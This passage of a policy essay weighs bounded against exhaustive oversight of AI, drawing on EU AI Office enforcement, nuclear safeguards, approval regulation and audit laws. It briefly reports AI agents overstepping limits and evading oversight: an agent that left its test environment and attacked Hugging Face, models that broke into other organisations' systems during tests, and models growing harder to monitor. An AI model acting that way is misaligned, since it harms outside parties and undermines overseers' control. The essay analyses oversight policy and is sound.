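Suppose one tool summarises documents and gets 95 per cent right, while another writes code and gets 60 per cent right. If the reviewer catches 70 per cent of the errors in both, 100 reviews will correct 3.5 summaries or 28 pieces of code, so the reviews should go to the code. But if the faults in the code are so subtle that the reviewer catches only 5 per cent of them, 100 reviews will correct just two pieces of code, and the reviewer would do more good checking the summaries, even though the code is much worse.

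Review time matters too. If the reviewer catches 70 per cent of the errors in both but each piece of code takes ten times as long, the hours needed for 100 summaries would correct only 2.8 pieces of code. In Azevedo's model, each result is either right or wrong, but a regulator would also have to weigh the harm. If a faulty piece of code does 100 times as much damage as a faulty summary, the reviewer should again check the code first.

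An error near the start of a connected workflow can spoil everything that depends on it, so Azevedo recommends improving the early stages first. The best place to intervene may therefore not be the worst stage. For a regulator, the nearest equivalent to an early stage might be a model that hundreds of other products are built on.

The rule can go badly wrong if the overseer looks only at corrected work. In one of Azevedo's examples, a system is right 67 per cent of the time before review and 90 per cent afterwards. Someone who sees only the second figure may conclude that the system no longer needs much review, and withdraw the review that raised its accuracy. Azevedo therefore wants separate records of the results before and after correction.

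Azevedo's evidence comes from simulations built on the paper's own assumptions and from one reconstructed workflow. Sending uncertain items to suitable reviewers raised quality from 0.545 to 0.579, on a scale where 1 means everything is right. Putting uncertain items first had a negligible advantage when the items were similar. The simulated systems also did not adapt to their reviewers, as real developers surely would. No regulator has tested the rule, so it is best read as a clear statement of a bounded programme's aim.

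### The AI Office's ladder

The AI Office can narrow its attention in stages. It can begin with the information requests and evaluations already described, under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act. Under Article 93, it can then order a developer to comply with its duties or reduce a risk and, in the most serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before ordering these measures, the office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, as Lawfare explains.

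The law attaches fines to each of these steps. Mondaq puts the maximum fine for ignoring or misleading the office at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Lawfare gives 1 per cent or €7.5 million for ignoring a request, but Article 101 of the Act sets the higher limit.

In practice, the office starts with informal talks. These are its "first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and it may use formal powers when talks are not sufficient.

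This arrangement suits a small office because the early steps take little time and the later, longer ones are rare. An overseer with 1,000 hours could spend ten hours on each of 30 written requests, 50 hours on each of four dialogues and 400 hours on a single full evaluation. This would cover all 30 developers, most of them only through written requests, and leave 100 hours in reserve.

The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, who represents AI developers in the EU. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, which was probably when the news came out, since Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that Virkkunen posted about them that weekend. Developers of models with systemic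 risk had to answer extra questions about their additional duties.

The office questioned selected companies. It asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data, none of which had published the required summary of that data or taken part in the informal talks. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, independent evaluation and how they monitor models already in use. Lawfare adds that companies outside the EU's code of practice can expect more requests than those that signed it.

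However, a company's cooperation is a doubtful guide to the danger its models pose. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the code, and neither had been avoiding the office. Yet in July an agent running on OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. A regime that questioned only uncooperative companies would not have been examining either one.

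Questions to the two companies continued into the autumn. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

The same month, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three groups that work on AI policy, urged EU leaders in an open letter to ensure that the office would escalate if necessary. They pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asked for the capacity to verify them. Relying on these declarations is a serious weakness in any programme that narrows its focus in stages. If written answers raise suspicion about only half of the developers with a serious fault, and a full evaluation finds 80 per cent of such faults,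 the office will find 40 per cent at best.

Evaluators also need a place to test models. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission was building its own secure test environments in September so that it would not have to rely on developers' accounts of their models.

### A database that tried to analyse everything

The National Vulnerability Database shows what happens when an exhaustive programme has too few people. The database is a public record of software security flaws, maintained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For years, NIST's analysts tried to examine every reported flaw, recording how severe it was, what kind of mistake had caused it and which products it affected. Security teams around the world used this analysis to decide which flaws to fix first.

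In February 2024 the analysis slowed almost to a halt. NIST blamed the growing number of reports and a change in the support it received from other agencies. It hired a contractor and expected to clear the backlog by the end of September, but missed that date. By March 2025 the analysts were back to their old pace, but reports had risen by 32 per cent in 2024 and the backlog was still growing. A team that had only just kept up before such a rise would leave about a quarter of incoming reports unanalysed after it.

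In April 2025, NIST set aside flaws published before 2018. In 2026, it stopped trying to analyse every flaw and began prioritising, with flaws that attackers were already exploiting among its high priorities.

The database is a strong illustration of the first step in the case for bounded oversight. It was rationing its analysis from February 2024, whatever its stated aim, and many users found out only when new entries arrived without the usual details. If the programme had been openly limited, users would at least have known which flaws to analyse for themselves. They would still have lacked the missing analysis, however, and a small company without security staff may have had no other source for it.

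The example applies only partly to AI. NIST could put exploited flaws first because another US agency keeps a catalogue of them, but a flaw is listed there only after somebody has begun to use it. That delay may be tolerable for most software, where a repair can still protect everyone who has not yet been attacked. Waiting for known misuse would be a poor way to decide which AI models to test for the ability to help with biological weapons, because the first known case might be a catastrophe.

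### Whether priorities follow headlines

Laura Lazaro Cabrera, who warned against spending everything on cybersecurity and loss of control, also told Dagens PS that headlines should not steer enforcement. She has since become co-chair of the forum that advises the Commission on the AI Act. The office's remit also covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

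Some evidence suggests that cybersecurity has come first. *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) reported just before enforcement began that observers expected the office to start with safety and security. In July, Virkkunen announced new capacity for evaluating models, especially in cybersecurity, which she hoped would be working by 2027 (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). She later said that the risks were mainly in cybersecurity for now, though she also warned about biological weapons (*Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, cash.ch).

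The office has worked on more than cybersecurity, since the requests to more than 30 companies were about copyright and training data. It is also reasonable for an overseer to react when agents break into other companies' computers, because the break-ins are evidence about the agents. But some risks produce many small incidents, while others produce hardly any before a very large one. An office that moves its staff after every incident will end up with plenty of people working on cyberattacks and few on pathogens.

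Touzet shares this concern. She suggested cyber risks as a possible starting point but said that the office should not ignore biological risks or loss of control because nobody had seen a warning shot. She and Lazaro Cabrera disagree less than it may seem, because Touzet wants to limit the number of companies, while Lazaro Cabrera objects to limiting the kinds of risk. An office could examine five developers for every systemic risk in its remit. That would still require specialists in each risk, and a staff of 40 can't include many. A bounded plan could also reserve a fixed share of staff hours for risks that have produced no incidents, and keep those hours in place when incidents occur elsewhere.

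Pressure from industry and its allies is harder to guard against. Soares reports that after the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google in July under another digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. Officials who set priorities can quietly move a powerful company down the list. They can't tell a minister that they have no choice, as they could if the law required them to inspect every developer. Informal talks make this worse because outsiders can't see whether the office dropped a question for a good reason.

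Published criteria help a little, but a fixed minimum of oversight for every company would help more. Lawfare describes one option, which is to ask every company that signed the code of practice to show how it is meeting its commitments. The office would then choose only where to investigate further. These requests would use some of the capacity that a bounded programme is meant to protect, but little enough to be worthwhile.

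### Whether "bounded" excuses underfunding

A government that doesn't want to pay for oversight can use risk-based regulation to present a staff shortage as a strategy. An office that copes well with too few people may also not be given more. When the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect, the 38 extra posts proposed for it still depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

Better priorities cannot make up for any shortage, however large, and Azevedo's model gives a minimum. Suppose a system is right 55 per cent of the time, its users need 80 per cent, and a reviewer catches 65 per cent of the errors. The reviewer then has to check at least 85 per cent of the output:

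(0.80 − 0.55) / ((1 − 0.55) × 0.65) ≈ 0.85

If there is time to check only half the work, no choice of which half will be enough on average unless somebody can tell beforehand where the errors are. If users need 95 per cent, even checking everything will fall short. Azevedo concludes that in such cases the system should not do the work until somebody improves the system, strengthens the review or breaks the task into easier parts. In the paper's simulations, losing review capacity lowered quality by 0.106, about three times the gain from better routing and prioritising in a separate experiment.

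Supporters of bounded oversight can accept all this. Their argument is about how to use whatever capacity exists, and it doesn't imply that the capacity is adequate. The overseer in the example could publish its plan for 40 systems along with the 1,500 hours it would need for the other 60. Legislators might still refuse to pay, but they would be refusing a specific request, and after an accident it would be clear who had turned it down. If the overseer publishes only its plan for the 40 and calls the result a success, legislators have no reason to consider funding the rest.

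## The case for exhaustive oversight of the gravest risks

Most supporters of exhaustive oversight want it only for harms that nobody could repair afterwards, such as a pandemic that terrorists start with a model's help. They would let a regulator check just a sample of hiring tools or customer-service chatbots. A regulator that misses a biased hiring tool can still choose its next targets better and order the developer to fix the tool, but a catastrophe may leave no chance to do either.

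The exception has to be narrow, or it will soon cover most of AI. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) identify three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse that destroys the capacity to rebuild civilisation, and a lasting loss of human influence over the future. They point out that even an unprecedented global disaster may not lead to any of these, because people may still intervene, adapt or recover. Evidence that a model could do serious damage is therefore weak evidence that it could do permanent damage. Many advocates set a lower threshold, because an attack that kills millions is irreversible for its victims even if civilisation recovers.

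### Weakest links and black balls

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described a kind of public good in which the least effort anyone makes determines what everybody gets. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, gives the rule as:

X = min(x₁, x₂, …, x_I)

For some public goods, the smallest individual contribution determines how much is available to the whole community. One example is a low island where each landowner builds the stretch of sea wall on his own land. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so a neighbour's higher wall doesn't help. If nine AI developers are closely supervised and a tenth is not supervised at all, then on this view the public is only as safe as the tenth developer is, and more work on the other nine is wasted.

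Hirshleifer concluded that people have more reason to do their share of a weakest-link good, because they can't rely on others to make up a shortfall. This is less reassuring for AI, where a developer that skimps on safety keeps the profit but shares the harm with everyone else.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point give people capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become much better at preventing crimes and cooperating with each other. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of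 the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever happened to them afterwards. In a world of eight billion, that would be over 8,000 people. Even certain arrest wouldn't deter these people, because they don't mind being caught. Bounded oversight relies partly on deterrence, so it offers little protection against them.

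He applies the same reasoning to governments. If a single misuse of some biological technology could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack the means of preventing it. But he accepts incomplete coverage of some other large dangers. Climate-damaging emissions, for example, build up slowly and governments can punish polluters later, so it is tolerable if a few escape.

Bostrom's bombers resemble some users of advanced models more than the companies that train them, which respond to fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. If a developer releases a model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, a single user who wants to make one could cause a catastrophe. Bostrom's argument therefore supports checking every model for such abilities before release more than it supports checking every developer's paperwork. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though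 he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### The chance of at least one catastrophe

A little probability makes the argument more exact. Suppose that N systems come into use, and each has a probability p of containing a fault that will cause a catastrophe unless a check finds it. The overseer checks a share c of the systems, chosen at random, with a detection rate of d. If the faults are independent and developers repair every fault the overseer finds, then:

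chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (1 − p(1 − cd))^N

The overseer finds any given fault with probability cd and misses it with probability 1 − cd. A given system therefore causes a catastrophe with probability p(1 − cd), and the chance that none of the N systems causes one is [1 − p(1 − cd)]^N.

The table uses an invented p of 2 per cent.

| Coverage | Detection rate | Risk with 20 systems | Risk with 200 systems |
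|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33% | 98% |
| 50% | 90% | 20% | 89% |
| 100% | 45% | 20% | 89% |
| 100% | 90% | 4% | 33% |

When harms are irreversible, the overseer cares about whether any happen at all, and extending coverage lowers that risk more as coverage nears completion. With 20 systems, checking the first half well lowers the risk by 13 percentage points, and checking the second half lowers it by another 16. With 200 systems, the first half lowers it by only 9 points and the second by 56, because a partial programme leaves many chances for something to go wrong. For repairable harms, the overseer would care about the total number instead, and each half would prevent equally many. This difference is the best mathematical reason for treating irreversible harms separately.

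But the two middle rows show the same risk. Checking ten of the 20 systems with a detection rate of 90 per cent is equivalent to checking all 20 at 45 per cent, since c and d appear in the formula only as a product. Irreversibility is an argument for more capacity, but by itself it gives no reason to prefer breadth to depth. If a check that finds 90 per cent of faults takes 25 hours, checking ten systems takes 250 hours, and checking all 20, which brings the risk down to 4 per cent, takes 500. A law that requires the overseer to check all 20 in the original 250 hours may achieve nothing, and overseers with such mandates have sometimes made very thin checks.

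Even a 4 per cent risk is not low if it recurs every year. If 20 new systems appear each year and the overseer checks them all but finds only 90 per cent of the faults, the total risk over ten years is 33 per cent, the same as in a single year without any checks. To keep the ten-year risk at 4 per cent, the overseer would have to find 99 per cent of the faults. People who take irreversible harm seriously therefore need a programme that can last for years without getting worse, which is also what supporters of bounded oversight want.

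Leaving out one system is less disastrous than the weakest-link rule implies. If the overseer checks 19 of the 20 systems with 90 per cent effectiveness and ignores the last, the total risk rises from 4 to nearly 6 per cent. The rule is more accurate if the neglected system is unusually dangerous, perhaps because a careless developer has looked for the gap in oversight. If that system has a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophic fault, the total risk is 23 per cent.

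Real faults are not independent either. If all 20 systems are built on the same model and share its fault, ten good checks will almost certainly find it, and checking the other ten adds hardly anything. If the test can't detect a certain kind of fault, the overseer can run it on all 20 systems and miss that fault every time. In both cases, full coverage is worth less than the table suggests.

### A treaty that counts chips

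The most thorough proposal for AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. MIRI expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all mental tasks, to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like present methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's Technical Governance Team (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict both the training of AI models and some of the research behind them.

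The treaty sets its limits by counting the arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training uses. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is strict enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025 that used about four times that amount.

Nobody can enforce these limits without knowing where the chips are. The treaty would therefore ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s (Nvidia chips made for AI), or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which a small company could afford. At half their peak speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, they would take about four years to reach the 10^24 limit. They could pass 10^22 in about two weeks, so the rule would still leave some medium-sized training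 unmonitored.

Scher and colleagues defend the low threshold with a version of the irreversibility argument. They argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, because a hidden cluster large enough to train a dangerous model stays large enough no matter how many monitored chips the rest of the world installs. This is their reply to people who think it is enough to track new chips because these will soon far outnumber the old ones.

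Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips, and governments would look for hidden ones through sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers. The inspectors' basic task would be to check whether chips are training new models or only running old ones. This should take less skill than judging whether a model is safe, and each check should take less time if chips can eventually report their own use. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a similar system in which a new international agency receives reports of computation directly from the hardware and can lower the limits when algorithms improve.

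Improving algorithms are the treaty's greatest difficulty. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, the treaty would have to lower its limit from 16 chips to less than one after three years to give the same protection. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and consider it morally undesirable. They would rather restrict the research that makes training more efficient. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so inspectors could keep track of them through interviews and other sources.

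The proposal shows that a regime can oversee AI exhaustively without testing every model, by counting the physical resources that dangerous models require. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on an agreement between two rivals, neither of which was ready to sign it in 2025.

### Approval before release

A less drastic proposal would require AI companies to get permission, as drug companies do. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation. The regulator requires a company to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step, such as selling it. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that the idea deserves serious consideration for the most advanced models, and would in some cases require approval even to develop one. It cites drug and aircraft regulation as successes.

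Under approval regulation, as under Naito's cap on submissions, a shortage of reviewers delays systems rather than letting their risks go unexamined. If the overseer with 1,000 hours a year receives 100 new systems annually and needs 25 hours for each, it decides on 40 and the queue grows by 60. After five years, 300 systems are waiting, enough for seven and a half years of work. Developers would complain long before that, and legislators would have to pay for more reviewers or exempt some of the systems.

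A company has more to lose under such a regime than under one that relies on fines. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that rich technology companies budget for fines as an ordinary cost. The EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover for misleading the AI Office would hurt, but a company that can't sell its new model earns nothing from it. Carpenter and Ezell add that drug companies have a reason to behave well even when no decision is pending, because their profits depend on later approvals.

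Carpenter and Ezell explain why the scheme works for drugs but do not recommend it for AI. A drug regulator knows what the product is, because the molecule doesn't change. It knows which companies are developing drugs and running trials. Doctors have studied the likely harms, such as liver damage, for decades, and trials enroll enough patients for statistics to be useful. Few of these conditions hold for advanced AI. A customer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools after approval, and it is unclear how much change makes it a new product. Nobody has a full list of what could go wrong. Testers also tend to look for failures that somebody has already imagined. Similarly, the financial stress tests before 2008 didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

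Approval at release may also come too late. A drug that fails its trials stays off the market and harms few people, but someone can steal an unreleased model, and the developer may already be using it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test, which a release permit does not control. Some proposals would therefore require approval before a large training run begins, although the regulator would then have to decide before there is a model to test.

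Drug regulators are also much stricter before approval than afterwards. In a study that Carpenter and Ezell cite, companies had fulfilled within five years only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research on drugs approved in 2008. An AI regulator that used most of its staff to review models before release might find it equally hard to monitor models whose behaviour changes afterwards.

These objections to copying the FDA are serious, but they are weaker against a narrow permit. A government could require approval only for the few developers that train the largest models, and only for specific abilities such as help with biological weapons. The regulator would know which companies to watch and roughly what to test for. *Certified Safe* itself recommends that governments do preparatory work before they apply approval regulation to frontier models.

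### Nuclear material and the limits of a complete count

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has spent decades trying to account for all nuclear material. It inspects civil nuclear sites to verify that governments aren't diverting material to weapons. Under a comprehensive agreement, its safeguards cover all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, including material the government has not declared.

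The IAEA has turned this remit into two measurable goals. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material that might be enough for a nuclear bomb, set at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. A timeliness goal is how soon the agency should detect that such an amount has gone missing. In July 2025 the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that the timeliness goal for highly enriched uranium is one month.

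The deadlines are based on the time a country would need to turn the material into parts for a bomb. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the calculation assumes the country has already built the secret facilities and tested the other components. This assumption is cautious, but a month between inspections may still be too long. The IAEA estimates that uranium already in metal form takes only seven to ten days to convert, so a country that diverted it just after one inspection could finish the parts before the next.

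Even this regime has thresholds and exemptions. An instrument that contains a few grams of material can be exempt, and ordinary safeguards procedures don't apply to ore still at the mine. The IAEA says in its glossary that absolute assurance is impossible. It aims for credible assurance, and expects the risk of early detection to deter governments.

The worst failure involved undeclared sites. Before 1991, inspectors concentrated on material at the facilities governments had declared, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside its declared activities. An agency can visit every site on its list and still miss the one that matters. An AI regulator would have the same problem if it checked every registered model while somebody trained an unregistered one.

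The IAEA responded by seeking wider powers and redistributing its effort. The Additional Protocol, a model agreement from 1997, gives inspectors more information and access in countries that accept it. The agency also began to assess each country as a whole. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) trace this change from the pre-1991 system through "integrated safeguards" to the present "State-level concept", in which the agency draws up a separate plan for each country. Countries with large civil nuclear industries, such as Canada and Japan, had previously received many inspections because they had so much nuclear material. Now the agency may accept longer gaps between checks where it has concluded that a country has no undeclared material.

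By the end of 2018, the IAEA had plans for 130 countries holding 97 per cent of the relevant nuclear material (*The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018*, 2019). The most famous exhaustive regime has thus adopted some methods of bounded oversight. Every country with an agreement is still subject to inspection, but how much the agency inspects depends on what it already knows.

The IAEA needed to economise. In 2024 its inspectors carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, a little more than two per location on average, and its head of safeguards expected the work to keep growing. In an undated brochure, the agency complains that funding has not kept pace with demand. Its budget has been fairly dependable but does not grow automatically with its workload.

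The agency is also unusually open about what it doesn't know. *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, in Nuclear Engineering International, reports that in 2024 the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 countries with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. For 61 others, it concluded only that the declared material remained in peaceful use. Some countries with very little material still have an old agreement that limits inspections, and the IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about them. AI overseers could do the same with little effort by publishing a list of the models about which they can't draw a conclusion.

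Skilled inspectors and a clear legal duty are useless without access. After the military attacks of June 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could not visit the damaged sites in Iran, and in February 2026 it stopped all inspections there because of the conflict. In June 2026 it reported resuming one routine inspection, at the Bushehr power plant (IAEA, 2026). By then it had been unable to check the nuclear material at the attacked sites for almost a year, against a goal of one month.

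### Inspectors who stay at the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further and stations its own inspectors at power plants. It began doing so in the late 1970s and has traditionally kept at least two at each site. They live nearby, can enter the plant at any time, attend meetings, and watch repairs. The commission moves them after at most seven years so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect.

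Stationing inspectors at every reactor site is less expensive than it sounds. The country's 94 reactors stand at about 54 sites, so two inspectors at each come to about 108 people, under 4 per cent of the commission's staff, though specialists from regional offices support them. Federal law also requires the commission to recover most of its budget through fees from the companies it licenses. This protects it from some of the pressure that has frozen other regulators' budgets, although Congress still decides how much it may spend.

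Resident inspectors also check only a sample of what happens at a plant. Their programme sets how many repairs, tests and safety systems they inspect, and they choose which ones partly by risk. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had kept inspectors at the plant while the cavity grew, but they did not find it.

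Placing two resident inspectors at each of ten advanced AI developers would take 20 people, half of the AI Office's safety unit. The idea is attractive because a resident could notice an unreported training run or a change to a model's safeguards that a visitor would miss. But resident inspectors at a nuclear power plant know how a reactor should run, and the plant changes slowly. An AI company may change its model every few weeks, and there is no agreement yet on what its inspectors should look for.

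Nuclear oversight has lasted partly because there are few sites, the dangerous material is hard to make, and inspectors can weigh it. AI chips share some of these advantages, since few companies can make the best ones and large clusters use a great deal of electricity. Trained models share almost none of them, because anyone who obtains a copy can make another in minutes, with no equivalent of the week or more that a government needs to turn uranium into a weapon. The nuclear precedent therefore supports the chip-counting part of MIRI's treaty much better than it supports a plan to track every dangerous model after release.

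### Complaints that an overseer may not ignore

Another argument for exhaustive oversight is based on people's rights, not the risk of catastrophe. If the law gives people a right to complain, the regulator owes each of them an answer, even if their complaint is minor and unlikely to succeed. A regulator that looks only at the most serious complaints may prevent more harm overall, but it wrongs the people it ignores.

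European data-protection law takes this position. Anyone who believes an organisation has mishandled their personal data can complain to a national authority, which must handle the complaint and investigate it to an appropriate extent. If the authority does not handle it, or says nothing for three months, the person can go to court.

The EU Court of Justice ruled on how far this duty goes on 9 January 2025, in case C-416/23. A man had sent the Austrian authority 77 complaints in about 20 months, and it refused to act on one of them because it considered them excessive. The law lets an authority refuse excessive requests or charge a fee for them, but the court ruled that a large number alone does not make complaints excessive. The authority must show that the person is abusing the right, for example by complaining to disrupt its work. The judges added that governments must give their authorities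 the resources to deal with the complaints they receive.

The court expected governments to find the hours needed to fulfil their duty, while supporters of bounded oversight start with the hours available. However, the ruling does not provide any reviewers, and a government that underfunds its authority may leave people waiting.

The duty sets only a minimum level of attention, so an authority can deal briefly with a simple complaint as long as it examines it properly. In an earlier case, C-768/21, the same court decided in September 2024 that an authority need not impose a fine or another corrective measure every time it finds a breach. Even so, if the overseer with 1,000 hours receives 500 complaints a year and spends an hour on each, it has time for only 20 full checks instead of 40.

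The AI Act is weaker on this point. Article 85 lets anyone complain to the national authority that enforces the rules on AI systems, and the authority must take complaints into account, but the article does not guarantee the complainant a decision. Many AI complaints will also concern personal data, and those can still go to the data-protection authority and receive the stronger protection there.

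The rights-based argument suits decisions about individuals, such as when an algorithm refuses a loan or stops a welfare payment. It does little to justify exhaustive checks of the most advanced models, since the possible victims of an engineered pandemic can't complain beforehand.

### Cost, surveillance and ordinary harms

Complete oversight of even a few risks has serious drawbacks, and paying inspectors is probably the least of them. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up useful AI, cost industry and investors money, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and surrender the American lead. They think the treaty is worth these losses because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction intolerable. Someone who puts the danger far lower will weigh the losses differently. If p is one in 10,000 instead of one in 50, the risk from 20 unchecked systems is 0.2 per cent,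 and complete checks at a 90 per cent detection rate reduce it to 0.02 per cent. That reduction may still justify a few hundred hours of testing, given what is at stake, but it is harder to argue that it justifies halting a whole field of research.

Nobody knows the true value of p, but Carpenter and Ezell warn against responding to that uncertainty by regulating for the worst imaginable case. Being able to describe the end of the world does not show that the strictest rule is the right one, and a fair assessment also has to consider how people would respond to the danger. Their warning is strongest for vague scenarios and less persuasive where testers have found that a particular model gives real help with a particular weapon.

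Surveillance is a more worrying drawback, because a government may misuse it long after the original danger has passed. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software alerts an official to anything suspicious. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of global output. He recognises that it could protect despots from rebellion and make ordinary people afraid to say anything unusual, and he doesn't claim that the benefits outweigh the dangers. But he points out that the system would take years to build, so a government that waited for clear proof of the threat might be too late.

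The AI proposals are much milder because they would monitor data centres, companies and a limited number of researchers, not whole populations. Scher and colleagues also argue that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence, which would be worse for freedom than inspections. This argument will persuade only readers who already expect superintelligence soon. The safeguards Scher and colleagues suggest, such as narrow legal powers and shared international control, are useful whether or not superintelligence arrives.

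Bostrom's more limited suggestions for biology may be the best model. Governments could have a few companies make DNA for everybody, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. Inspectors would monitor everything those companies do, without monitoring the rest of the population. The AI equivalent would be to monitor large data centres for as long as dangerous training needs them.

Exhaustive oversight of catastrophic risks can also draw attention away from people whom AI is already harming. An automated system is certain to discriminate against someone this year, while an AI-assisted pandemic may never happen. Britain's equality regulator, whose budget is frozen, could fairly ask why a remote danger should receive exhaustive oversight.

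A separate budget for the gravest risks would help, because the money for testing models would not come out of the equality regulator's funds. Nor would the two compete for all of the same staff, since a microbiologist who tests whether models can help to make a pathogen would not otherwise investigate hiring tools. But both jobs need people who understand how models work, and an agency that must fill every post in its catastrophe unit will hire them first.

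## The case for enlarging capacity or reducing the load

The overseer with 1,000 hours for 100 systems has to choose between checking 40 fully and checking all of them thinly only because it is 1,500 hours short. Some people would rather address the shortage by having developers pay for outside auditors, regulators automate routine checks, or companies release fewer models until reviewers catch up. If enough of these measures worked, the overseer could check every system properly, and it would matter much less whether bounded or exhaustive oversight is better in principle.

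### Private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, set out the most ambitious plan for outside help in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). A government would license several private regulators, either companies or non-profits, and AI developers would have to buy services from one of them. The government would set the outcomes it wanted, and each private regulator would choose its own methods, such as hardware controls or risk-assessment software. The private regulators would compete for customers, but not over how well they protect the public, because the government would hold them all to the same outcomes.

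The plan would leave the government with far fewer bodies to check. If five private regulators covered the 100 systems, an overseer with 1,000 hours could spend 200 on each regulator. Private regulators could also pay specialists more than a civil service can. The idea has gained some unexpected support from Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. He had long wanted to leave AI regulation to industry, but in 2024 he argued for a market in AI testing companies, according to Hadfield and Clark's later account, *Regulatory Markets* (2023).

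Outcomes are a poor guide to how well a private regulator prevents rare disasters. A lax regulator that allows a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year still has an 82 per cent chance of going ten years without one. During that time it would look as good as a careful competitor, and probably cheaper. The government would need its own testers to tell them apart, which would bring back part of the original shortage. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets will not work in all circumstances, and preventing catastrophes may be one of the exceptions.

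### The first audit laws

Illinois has adopted a simpler version, in which the developer hires an auditor but the state remains the regulator. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) is the first state law to require outside audits of the largest AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. It applies to companies that train the models requiring the most computing power and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, as Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* explains.

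Each developer must hire an auditor every year. The auditor may have no other financial ties to the developer, and its fee may not depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the report (Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards (DLA Piper, 2026).

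The auditor mainly judges whether the company has complied with the Act, which largely means whether it has followed its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. Even so, the audit duty goes further than the laws in California and New York, which only require large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

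The audits won't need an enormous workforce. If the law covers ten developers and each annual audit takes four people three months, the work would total 120 person-months a year. That is ten full-time auditors, equal to a quarter of the staff in the AI Office's safety unit. The state would not have to pay for any of them.

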